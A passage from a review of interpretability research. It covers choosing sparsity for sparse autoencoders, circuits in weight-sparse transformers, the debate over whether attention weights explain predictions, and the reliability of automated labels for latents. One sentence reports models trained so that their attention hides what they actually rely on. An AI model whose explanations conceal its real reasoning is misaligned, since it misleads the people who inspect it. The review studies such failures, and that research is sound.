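Some interpretability scores also include sparsity. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs by how differently their latents respond to contrasting stories about the same subject. It includes a sparsity term because the term raised its rank correlation with an existing benchmark from 0.55 to 0.71. The two scores therefore agree better when one accounts for sparsity, but neither compares an SAE's latents with the features the model actually uses.

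Correcting L0 late in training may not fix latents that the SAE has already learned incorrectly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually raised L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11, many latents stayed wrong, but the SAE learned the right features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11.

The correct L0 is unknown for a real language model, so they looked for a sign of mixing. Latents that contain pieces of the same features should point in more similar directions, so they averaged the similarity over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions $d_i$:

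$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert .$$

On the artificial data, this measure was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers restricted to a few latents were also best at detecting known concepts when L0 was around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

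The exact value of the best L0 is uncertain. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range of L0, and it is recommended more for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding the best one. The best L0 also seems to depend on the test. In the absorption study, first-letter latents for the same model were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others mixed more features, so perhaps no single value suits every latent.

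Choosing SAEs for stability could make the problem worse, because Gerasimov and colleagues' sparser TopK SAEs were also more stable. If the right L0 for GPT-2 is higher than the values they tried, choosing for stability would favor the less accurate SAE.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

An SAE can also fail when its L0 is correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it had the right size and sparsity. They tested a simpler setting, where every feature was equally common, and a more realistic one, where a few features were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in language models.

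The tests covered TopK and three other sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs. BatchTopK keeps the most active latents across a batch of inputs, so the number kept can vary from one input to the next. JumpReLU learns the threshold above which a latent counts as active, and Matryoshka SAEs are hierarchical.

| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, most rare |
|---|---|---|
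| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the realistic setting, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka also reached about 0.67 in the simpler setting, where they recovered almost none of the true features. An explained variance of this size therefore does not show that an SAE has found the right features. Templeton and colleagues reported a similar value for Claude 3 Sonnet.

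Nearly all the features that the SAEs did recover were common. Learning a feature that appears once in 100,000 inputs does little to reduce the reconstruction error that an SAE is trained to minimize.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. That would favour sparsity, if researchers enforce it in the right way. TopK also did best on another artificial dataset, in which the features were correlated. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three designs, although all four explained at least 84% of the variance.

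They doubt that this advantage carries over to language models, because on Gemma-2-2B even TopK SAEs with some components frozen at random values were competitive with fully trained ones. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

They also argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because features in a real model are correlated, but this is not certain. Their artificial activations have one active feature for every five dimensions. Their main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or about one for every 14. If the real number of active features is close to 160, those features may interfere with each other less than the artificial ones did.

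### When the model itself is sparse

Researchers trained all these SAEs to give sparse explanations without knowing how sparse the model was. Even if a sparse explanation exists, others may be equally sparse. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that some of a language model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as SAE latents do.

Sparse explanations of computation across several layers can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports experiments on a small model of Boolean logic whose workings were known. Cross-layer transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs. For instance, if A causes B and B causes C, the explanation might show A causing C directly.

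A defender of sparsity can reply that these failures come from forcing a sparse explanation onto a dense model. If the model itself is sparse, a faithful explanation should be sparse too, and researchers can ensure this by building a sparse model. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this the big advantage of setting most of a model's weights to zero, which leaves only a few connections through which its parts can interact.

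In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained sparse transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many others, so they expected each concept to stay in one place.

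They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether a piece of code should close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task while every unit outside the circuit was held at its average activity. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the string should close.

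Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit was sufficient for its task by holding the rest of the model at its average activity. When they instead disabled the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance fell severely. For three tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple, they spent about a day on each circuit and tested their descriptions of individual units by changing the units' activity.

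The most convincing check tested a prediction about the whole model. The circuit that tracks nested lists seemed to detect opening brackets and average the result over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused an error, as the explanation predicted. A description that merely sounded plausible probably wouldn't have predicted such specific errors.

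Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability and do not claim to have proved that their circuits are faithful. They say that full confidence would need some version of causal scrubbing, a stricter test. In that test, replacing an irrelevant unit's activity with any value it normally takes should make no difference, and neither should swapping two values of a relevant unit if the description gives them the same meaning. Their circuits do not fully pass, and those for harder tasks also contain units that do several jobs.

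It is also unclear whether the method can explain the models people use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They tried linking a sparse model to a dense one so that changes to a unit in the first would carry over to the second. On two tasks, such changes shifted the dense model's output in the expected direction, but the researchers call the result preliminary.

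*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reports a replication that raises a more direct challenge. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But the search could also find a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy on this task, compared with around 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

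Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The search for circuits used only sentences about two people of different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Many circuits apparently did this, because they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model chose correctly in 81% of those cases, so it must have been doing something else. Searches from different seeds found circuits that behaved very differently on the same-gender sentences.

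The replication attributes the unfaithfulness to the search method rather than the sparse models. A search through thousands of units can find a small set that produces the right output in a way the full model doesn't. In one circuit, an attention head that normally focused on the name spread its attention evenly, and the circuit still worked because the remaining units responded almost only to names. The replication also set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average activity. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but the replication's author suspects in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful ones, so the results may overstate the problem in the original work.

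Even a circuit that the model uses may be only part of the explanation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. On average, 20 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's confidence in the correct next word. But when the researchers removed those neurons, the correct word kept more than a fifth of its original probability for five of the prompts, which suggests that other pathways supported the same answer.

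A unit that has one function on a narrow task may also have another elsewhere. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) therefore tests whether people can understand individual weights across all the training data instead of on one task at a time.

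## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Gao and colleagues had to search for the small circuits they offered as explanations, whereas a model computes attention weights on every input while producing its answer. These weights often concentrate on a few words, so they look like a sparse explanation of the answer. In 2019 researchers began to argue over whether the weights explain the answer at all.

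### Why a peaked weighting looks like a reason

Because attention weights sum to 1, a reader can easily take them for each word's share of influence on the model's decision. The softmax function that produces them also exaggerates differences between the words' scores. If one word in a ten-word sentence has a score of 5 and the other nine have a score of 1, that word gets a weight of about 0.86 and each of the others less than 0.02. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, warn that such a large weight can mislead, because the decision may depend on items with small weights.

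The weights also apply to internal vectors, not to words. Most of the models in the 2019 dispute had a recurrent encoder before the attention layer. It reads the text in both directions, so the vector $h_t$ at one word can contain information from the whole text. In a classifier with two classes, the output is then

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big),$$

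where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Each position contributes one number, $\theta \cdot h_t$, and the output depends only on the weighted average of these numbers. Suppose three positions have the numbers −6, −4.6 and −3.2. Putting all the weight on the middle one gives a probability of 0.01, but so does splitting the weight equally between the other two. The two weightings would produce heatmaps with no word in common.

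### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and replacing them with very different weights should change the output. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

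They compared attention with the gradient and with leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With a recurrent encoder, attention's average agreement across the datasets ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from the way a recurrent encoder mixes words together.

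Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth. They also concede that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise and could lower the correlation between attention and these measures. But the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was generally much higher.

Next, they held the rest of the model fixed and shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. The output often barely moved, even when one word had held most of the weight. In the film review that scored 0.01 with the weight on "waste", the median change in output was 0.006. They also searched for the weighting that differed most from the original while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01. For the same review, they found one that highlighted "was" and still gave 0.01. They measured the difference between weightings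 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weightings and about 0.69 for weightings with no overlap. For many texts, they found weightings close to that maximum.

The main exception was a model trained to detect diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When it predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output, perhaps because a few words are almost enough to establish the diagnosis.

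These experiments show that the output often depends little on the weights. The output may still have depended on the word "waste", because the encoder could have carried that word's influence into the vector for "was". Jain and Wallace also accept that a prediction may have several sufficient reasons, though they think a model should then highlight all of them.

Serrano and Smith, working at the same time, applied an easier test to attention. They ignored the encoder and asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. They set one vector's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

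In one group of models, the final attention layer weighs whole sentences. In 8.7% of cases on questions from Yahoo Answers, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision and removing a random one did not. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases, so a high weight carried some information. But in 84% to 90% of cases across the four datasets, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith note that a question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any of which is enough. Removing one would then have no effect even if the model had used it, which is a general problem with removal tests.

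Serrano and Smith then removed items from the highest attention weight down until the decision changed, and compared this order with others. The attention order often needed fewer removals than a random order. But in every model with an encoder, the cases where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered the cases where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result with the simpler encoder. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance, a milder claim than the title *Attention is not Explanation*.

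### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out convincing but objected to the alternative weightings. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights directly, one text at a time, whereas a model computes its weights with parameters learned along with all its others. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so a classifier averages 179 numbers into one, and many weightings will give the same result. A trained model might never produce those weightings. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that even a realistic alternative would not refute the original, because attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

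Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. They retrained each one with equal attention weights on every word and compared F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. On two sets of news articles, the score fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain a model that does not need it. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) likewise found that attention made little difference to classifying film reviews, and cautioned against generalising from text classification to other tasks. This is a fair criticism of the early experiments as a test of attention in general, but it does not make the heatmaps from these classifiers any more trustworthy.

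For the remaining datasets, they also trained a simple classifier that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, with attention weights fixed to those from other models. The table gives the F1 scores. Diabetes and Anemia contain hospital summaries, SST contains sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains whole reviews.

| Classifier and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
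| Full model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Full model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the full model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from an alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

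The simple classifier did better with the full model's weights than with equal weights or its own, so the full model's weights evidently emphasized words that are useful for the task. This doesn't establish faithfulness, because a word can be useful for the task even if the full model didn't rely on it. Words highlighted by a person, for example, would probably help the simple classifier too.

To see how much attention normally varies, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the full model from eight seeds. On summaries without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the differences Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. But using equal weights on SST barely reduced the model's performance, and Wiegreffe and Pinter could later change the attention there almost at will without affecting the predictions. Stability across seeds therefore did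 not show that the model depended on its attention.

The last row of the table comes from alternatives that they trained as whole models. Each alternative model $a$ learned to imitate the original model $b$ while attending to different words, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b).$$

The left-hand term measures the difference between the two models' outputs, the right-hand term rewards a difference in attention, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On IMDb, one alternative's attention differed from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. Its outputs differed by only about two percentage points on average, and its F1 score was 0.905. Realistic alternatives therefore exist, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found them harder to produce than the hand-made weightings had suggested.

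The same model's weights gave the simple classifier a score of only 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention has learned something meaningful that the alternatives lack. The result also supports the other side, because the alternative model classified reviews as well as the original while putting its weight on less helpful words.

Each model's attention could still be faithful to its own computation, so a trained alternative shows that an attention map is not the only possible explanation of a prediction, but not whether the map is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether people want plausible or faithful explanations. They say their results should give pause to anyone hoping for "one true, faithful interpretation", so on faithfulness they are closer to Jain and Wallace than the papers' titles suggest.

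Later work narrowed some of these claims. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports attempts to train alternatives for question answering and natural language inference, none of which produced attention that differed from the original. However, Pruthi and colleagues trained models whose attention conceals what they rely on. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also emphasises this danger. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a 2022 overview of the debate concluded that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task. Bastings and Filippova, cited in *Order in the Court* (2021), wondered why researchers cared whether attention was faithful when saliency methods already existed.

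### Training attention to match human highlights

If many weightings lead to nearly the same output, researchers can train a model to use one that people find convincing. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) did this in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* for models that predict how one party in a sentence feels about another. They added a loss term that pulled attention towards the words annotators had marked as expressing the feeling. On MPQA, a dataset of sentences annotated for opinions, accuracy at classifying known relations as positive, neutral or negative rose from 62.4% to 68.7%.

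The researchers then showed people the attention of the trained and untrained versions side by side, using only sentences that both versions had classified correctly. In about 700 judgements, people preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the untrained attention 18.0% of the time. The rest were draws.

To test faithfulness, the researchers masked each word in turn and found the word $i$ whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. They then added up the attention on every word ranked above it:

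$$\text{mass needed} = \sum_{j:\,\alpha_j > \alpha_i} \alpha_j .$$

A score of 0 means that attention ranks the most influential word first, and random attention should score about 0.5. On MPQA, the trained attention, which people preferred, scored 0.688, which is worse than chance. A reader working down from the highest weight would have needed to check about 17 words on average to find the most influential one. This score is for the trained attention alone, so it does not show that the training made attention less faithful. It also measures only the rank of the single most influential word, and a model may rely on several words together.

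The same training worked well on GFBF, a dataset about whether one party helps or harms another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the untrained model put its weight on "Medicare" and the trained one on "hurt". For correct predictions, the mass needed fell from 0.78 to 0.10. The researchers suspect that the results differed because of the annotations, which averaged less than two words on GFBF and more than four on MPQA. An annotator might mark "dissatisfaction over", for instance, when "dissatisfaction" alone is enough for the prediction. Training for plausibility made the attention more plausible on both datasets, but the attention was faithful only on GFBF.

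There is also reason to expect plausibility and faithfulness to diverge when a model exploits a bias in its data. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025; first published in 2021) discusses a standard inference dataset in which words about animals and the outdoors occur unusually often when one sentence follows from the other. If a model exploited this pattern, faithful attention would highlight words that look irrelevant to a reader who did not know about the bias. Training the attention to match human highlights could hide the shortcut, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the film about Iran.

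Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, treat the freedom to change attention as an opportunity. They acknowledge that it makes attention a weak explanation as far as faithfulness is concerned, but point out that it allows them to select a plausible map. They compared three additions to the training loss. One matches attention to human annotations, and another matches it to a rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives. The third penalises the entropy of the weights over a text of $L$ words,

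$$-\sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_i \log_L \alpha_i ,$$

which is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when one word has all the weight.

Human supervision made attention more plausible on all three of their datasets, and the entropy penalty also helped when it was not too strong. With a stronger penalty, a model that correctly judged that "Two children are on a rug" follows from a longer sentence put its attention on "rug" in the short sentence and "with" in the long one. This explanation is as sparse as possible, but "with" is a poor reason for the judgment. At the same setting, the F-score on this dataset fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. The researchers measured agreement with human annotations and accuracy at the task, but not faithfulness, so attention that scored higher could describe the model better or worse. Adding recurrent layers made attention less plausible with every training method, and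 the researchers doubt that their methods would work on deep transformers.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) measured both plausibility and faithfulness in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They trained one attention head of BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, to match the words that annotators had marked in social media posts. Plausibility, scored by overlap with those words, was 0.539, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention. The two tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. Removing the highlighted words should reduce the model's confidence if it relied on them, but confidence fell slightly less than with ordinary attention (0.417 against 0.447). Keeping only the highlighted words preserved confidence better than with ordinary attention.

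The evidence is mixed for Eilertsen and colleagues' claim that their explanations are more faithful. In Portuguese, removing the words they highlighted reduced confidence by 0.454, compared with 0.909 for explanations of the same type of model by LIME, which does not use attention. As they strengthened the training, overlap with the English annotations rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while the model's performance stayed about the same. BERT has 144 attention heads, and where this one puts its weight may not matter much to the classification.

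*Learning to Explain* (2026) goes further and argues that explanations should be judged by plausibility when people's understanding matters most. It trains a separate network to predict, from a transformer's attention patterns, which words annotators would mark. One reason it gives for favoring plausibility is that faithfulness tests are unreliable, since deleting words creates unnatural text and a model can compensate for the loss. Those difficulties are real, but plausibility does not measure faithfulness.

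### Attention in current transformers

The 2019 experiments mostly concerned classifiers with a single attention layer after a recurrent encoder. Transformers have many more attention weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) includes Llama 3.2 1B among its small models, which has 16 layers with 32 heads each, or 512 sets of weights at every position. Anyone who wants one heatmap must pick a head or average over them, and different choices can give different explanations.

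Average attention weights can fail to distinguish a model's successes from its failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model instructed not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the share of attention on the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The share on "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention as a routing signal rather than a direct indication of what information the model uses. Individual attention heads might still have behaved differently in the two cases.

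The broadest recent test comes from Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*. They studied seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, averaging attention over all layers and heads. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, removed the rest, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

$$\text{score retained} = \frac{s(\text{highlights}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})} .$$

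In Basu and Chakraborty's worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, an empty text 0.50, and the highlighted words "gorgeous seductive" 0.72. The highlights therefore retain 0.22 of the full text's 0.28 gain over the empty text, or 79%. Basu and Chakraborty then repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the highlights beat, so 50% is no better than chance.

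Attention's win rates ranged from 44.0% for GPT-2 on long film reviews to 94.9% for Qwen 2.5 on the same reviews. They also depended on how the other tokens were removed. For Llama 3.2 on natural language inference, attention won 86.4% of the time when the other tokens were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced with tokens from other texts. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both methods gave about 77%, which is better evidence that the highlighted tokens mattered. Rewording GPT-2's prompt could also lower attention's win rate on short reviews from 72.7% to 43.4%. Sun likewise considers how to validate such tests an open problem, because their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

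Gradients did worse than attention in these models. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, the gradient fell below 50% in 14 of 28 combinations of model and task, while attention did so in four. On short reviews, the gradient often picked out words such as "a" and "movie". Jain and Wallace had treated disagreement with gradients as evidence against attention, but the gradient would often be a poor standard in these models.

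Basu and Chakraborty also compared the win rates with human annotations for three of the models on natural language inference. Highlights that overlapped more with the words people had marked were no more likely to pass the test, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.04 for every model. Plausibility was therefore almost unrelated to faithfulness, at least as this test measures it. With about 400 examples per model, the comparison could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14.

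## What automated interpretability scores measure

Basu and Chakraborty could compare highlights with words that people had already marked. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no such human annotations, so researchers usually rely on autointerpretability scores, which measure how well a label predicts when its latent is active. They often also take a high score as a sign that the SAE has found concepts the model learned, which is a much stronger claim.

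### How a label gets its score

The procedure first runs a large amount of text through the model and records where a latent is active and how strongly. A language model then writes a label based on the excerpts with the strongest activations. A grading model, often the same language model, uses the label to predict the latent's activity on new texts, without access to the activations.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) scored these predictions by simulation. They labelled individual neurons of GPT-2, but researchers now use the same method for SAE latents. The grading model estimates how active the neuron is on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for each token.

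*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two methods that need less compute. In detection, the grading model decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the grading model decides whether the label fits all of them. For a label about the "tight end" position in American football, an example with "tight end" marked should pass, and one with "about" and "men" marked should fail. Researchers often report both scores as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

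A label's score depends heavily on the choice of test texts. EleutherAI, a research group that develops software for this procedure, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of its activations follow "don't" and have a strength of 9, while the other 70% follow "won't" and have a strength of 3. The strongest examples all contain "don't stop", so a language model might write the label "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow. It might also write "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, because the latent is inactive on "bus stop". The table shows how often each label would predict correctly if the latent were active in half of the test texts.

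| Active texts | Inactive texts | "'stop' after 'don't'" | "the word 'stop'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | Random | 100% | 100% |
| All strengths | Random | 65% | 100% |
| All strengths | Other uses of "stop" | 65% | 50% |

The narrow label looks perfect if the test uses only the strongest activations, although it misses 70% of all activations. Simulation would hide most of this failure. If the grading model predicted full activity after "don't" and none elsewhere, the correlation on the texts in the middle row would be 0.90, because the strong activations dominate the correlation. The broad label fails only when the test includes other uses of "stop", which seldom appear in random texts.

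### What a high score can miss

Researchers knew about this danger before the procedure became standard. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then checked the labels that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published for GPT-2 XL. One test asked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that mentioned the labelled concept and on no others. Another replaced the neuron's activation with its value on a different input and checked whether the model's behaviour changed as the label implied. The paper found that even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect. These were already the best of a large collection. OpenAI reports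 that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, and calls most of those neurons "not very interesting".

An incomplete label can also score well if the latent is rarely active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that is active on about one token in 10,000, when a text mentions either Socrates or Los Angeles. A random set of test texts would probably mention neither, so a grading model given the label "Socrates" would predict no activity and be right every time.

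Detection and fuzzing also don't account for activation strength. For each of 80 artificial latents, Zhang and Wang compared a correct explanation with one that swapped the texts that activate the latent strongly with those that activate it moderately. Scores based only on whether a latent is active were higher for the correct explanation for at most 22 of the 80. Zhang and Wang's own score, for which the grading model ranks three texts by activation, was higher for the correct explanation for all 80.

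They then ran this ranking test on more than 600 real SAEs. For the quarter of latents that contributed most to an SAE's total activity, the grading model ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. An ordinary average hides this small difference because it gives a latent that is rarely active the same weight as one that contributes to nearly every explanation.

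A description may accurately fit a latent's examples without showing what the latent misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this without labels. They showed a language model 15 excerpts that activated a latent, had it write 10 similar texts, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

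The new texts do not seem to be the cause of these failures. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. Feature absorption is one cause of such gaps. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that rare latents in TopK SAEs can also turn off when the text is merely paraphrased.

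### How stable the scores are

The score itself can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the latent. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly and changed one step of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

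where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance that comes from lasting differences between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the scores of a single latent. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. These are the results for Pythia-160M.

| Change | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random sample of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
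| Different model writing the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Same label in different words | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

With a new sample of texts from the same source, the ten latents with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Anyone who uses these scores to choose the best-labelled latents for closer study is therefore choosing largely at random. An intraclass correlation (ICC) can also be low because all the latents have about equally good labels, but the ranking would mean little then too.

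Averages over many latents are much steadier. The mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four collections of text. But grading choices explained more of the variation in scores than SAE design did, so a small difference between two papers' averages may only reflect different procedures. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the scores are reliable, and they point out that a reliable score could still fail to measure interpretability.

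### Labels for models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation test first used on saliency maps. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and also made three random versions of each model. The first had new random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance in each matrix as the trained weights. The second differed only in keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. The third used the model's weights from before training.

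In one control, the trained model received noise instead of token embeddings, with a new random vector each time a token occurred. Labels should be useless in this control because the same word never had the same vector twice.

A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 labelled and graded 100 latents from each SAE. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well in many settings. In another experiment, an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active latents per token reconstructed activations clearly worse than larger SAEs did, but its autointerpretability scores hardly differed from theirs.

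The labels did look different in kind. In a random version of the largest model, one latent was active on the word "small", and its label was about adjectives that describe size. Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label was about people or entities with authority over something. The SAE's latents seemed to detect individual tokens, and the language model that wrote the labels had sometimes invented a meaning for them.

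Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a latent's activity over the tokens in its strongest examples. Entropy is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and rises as the activity spreads over more. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in later layers.

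On the largest model, only the trained version had latents with both high entropy (they were active on many different tokens) and high scores (a label still predicted when they were active). High entropy alone does not indicate learning, because the noise control had high entropy everywhere. Heap and colleagues describe the entropy measure as preliminary, and it would miss anything a trained model learns about a single word.

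### What a random network preserves

A defender of the scores can reply that the labels for the random models may be true. Random weights scramble information without necessarily destroying it. Suppose that an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of the features present in the text and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random layer $W$ turns it into

$$x' = Wx = (WD)z .$$

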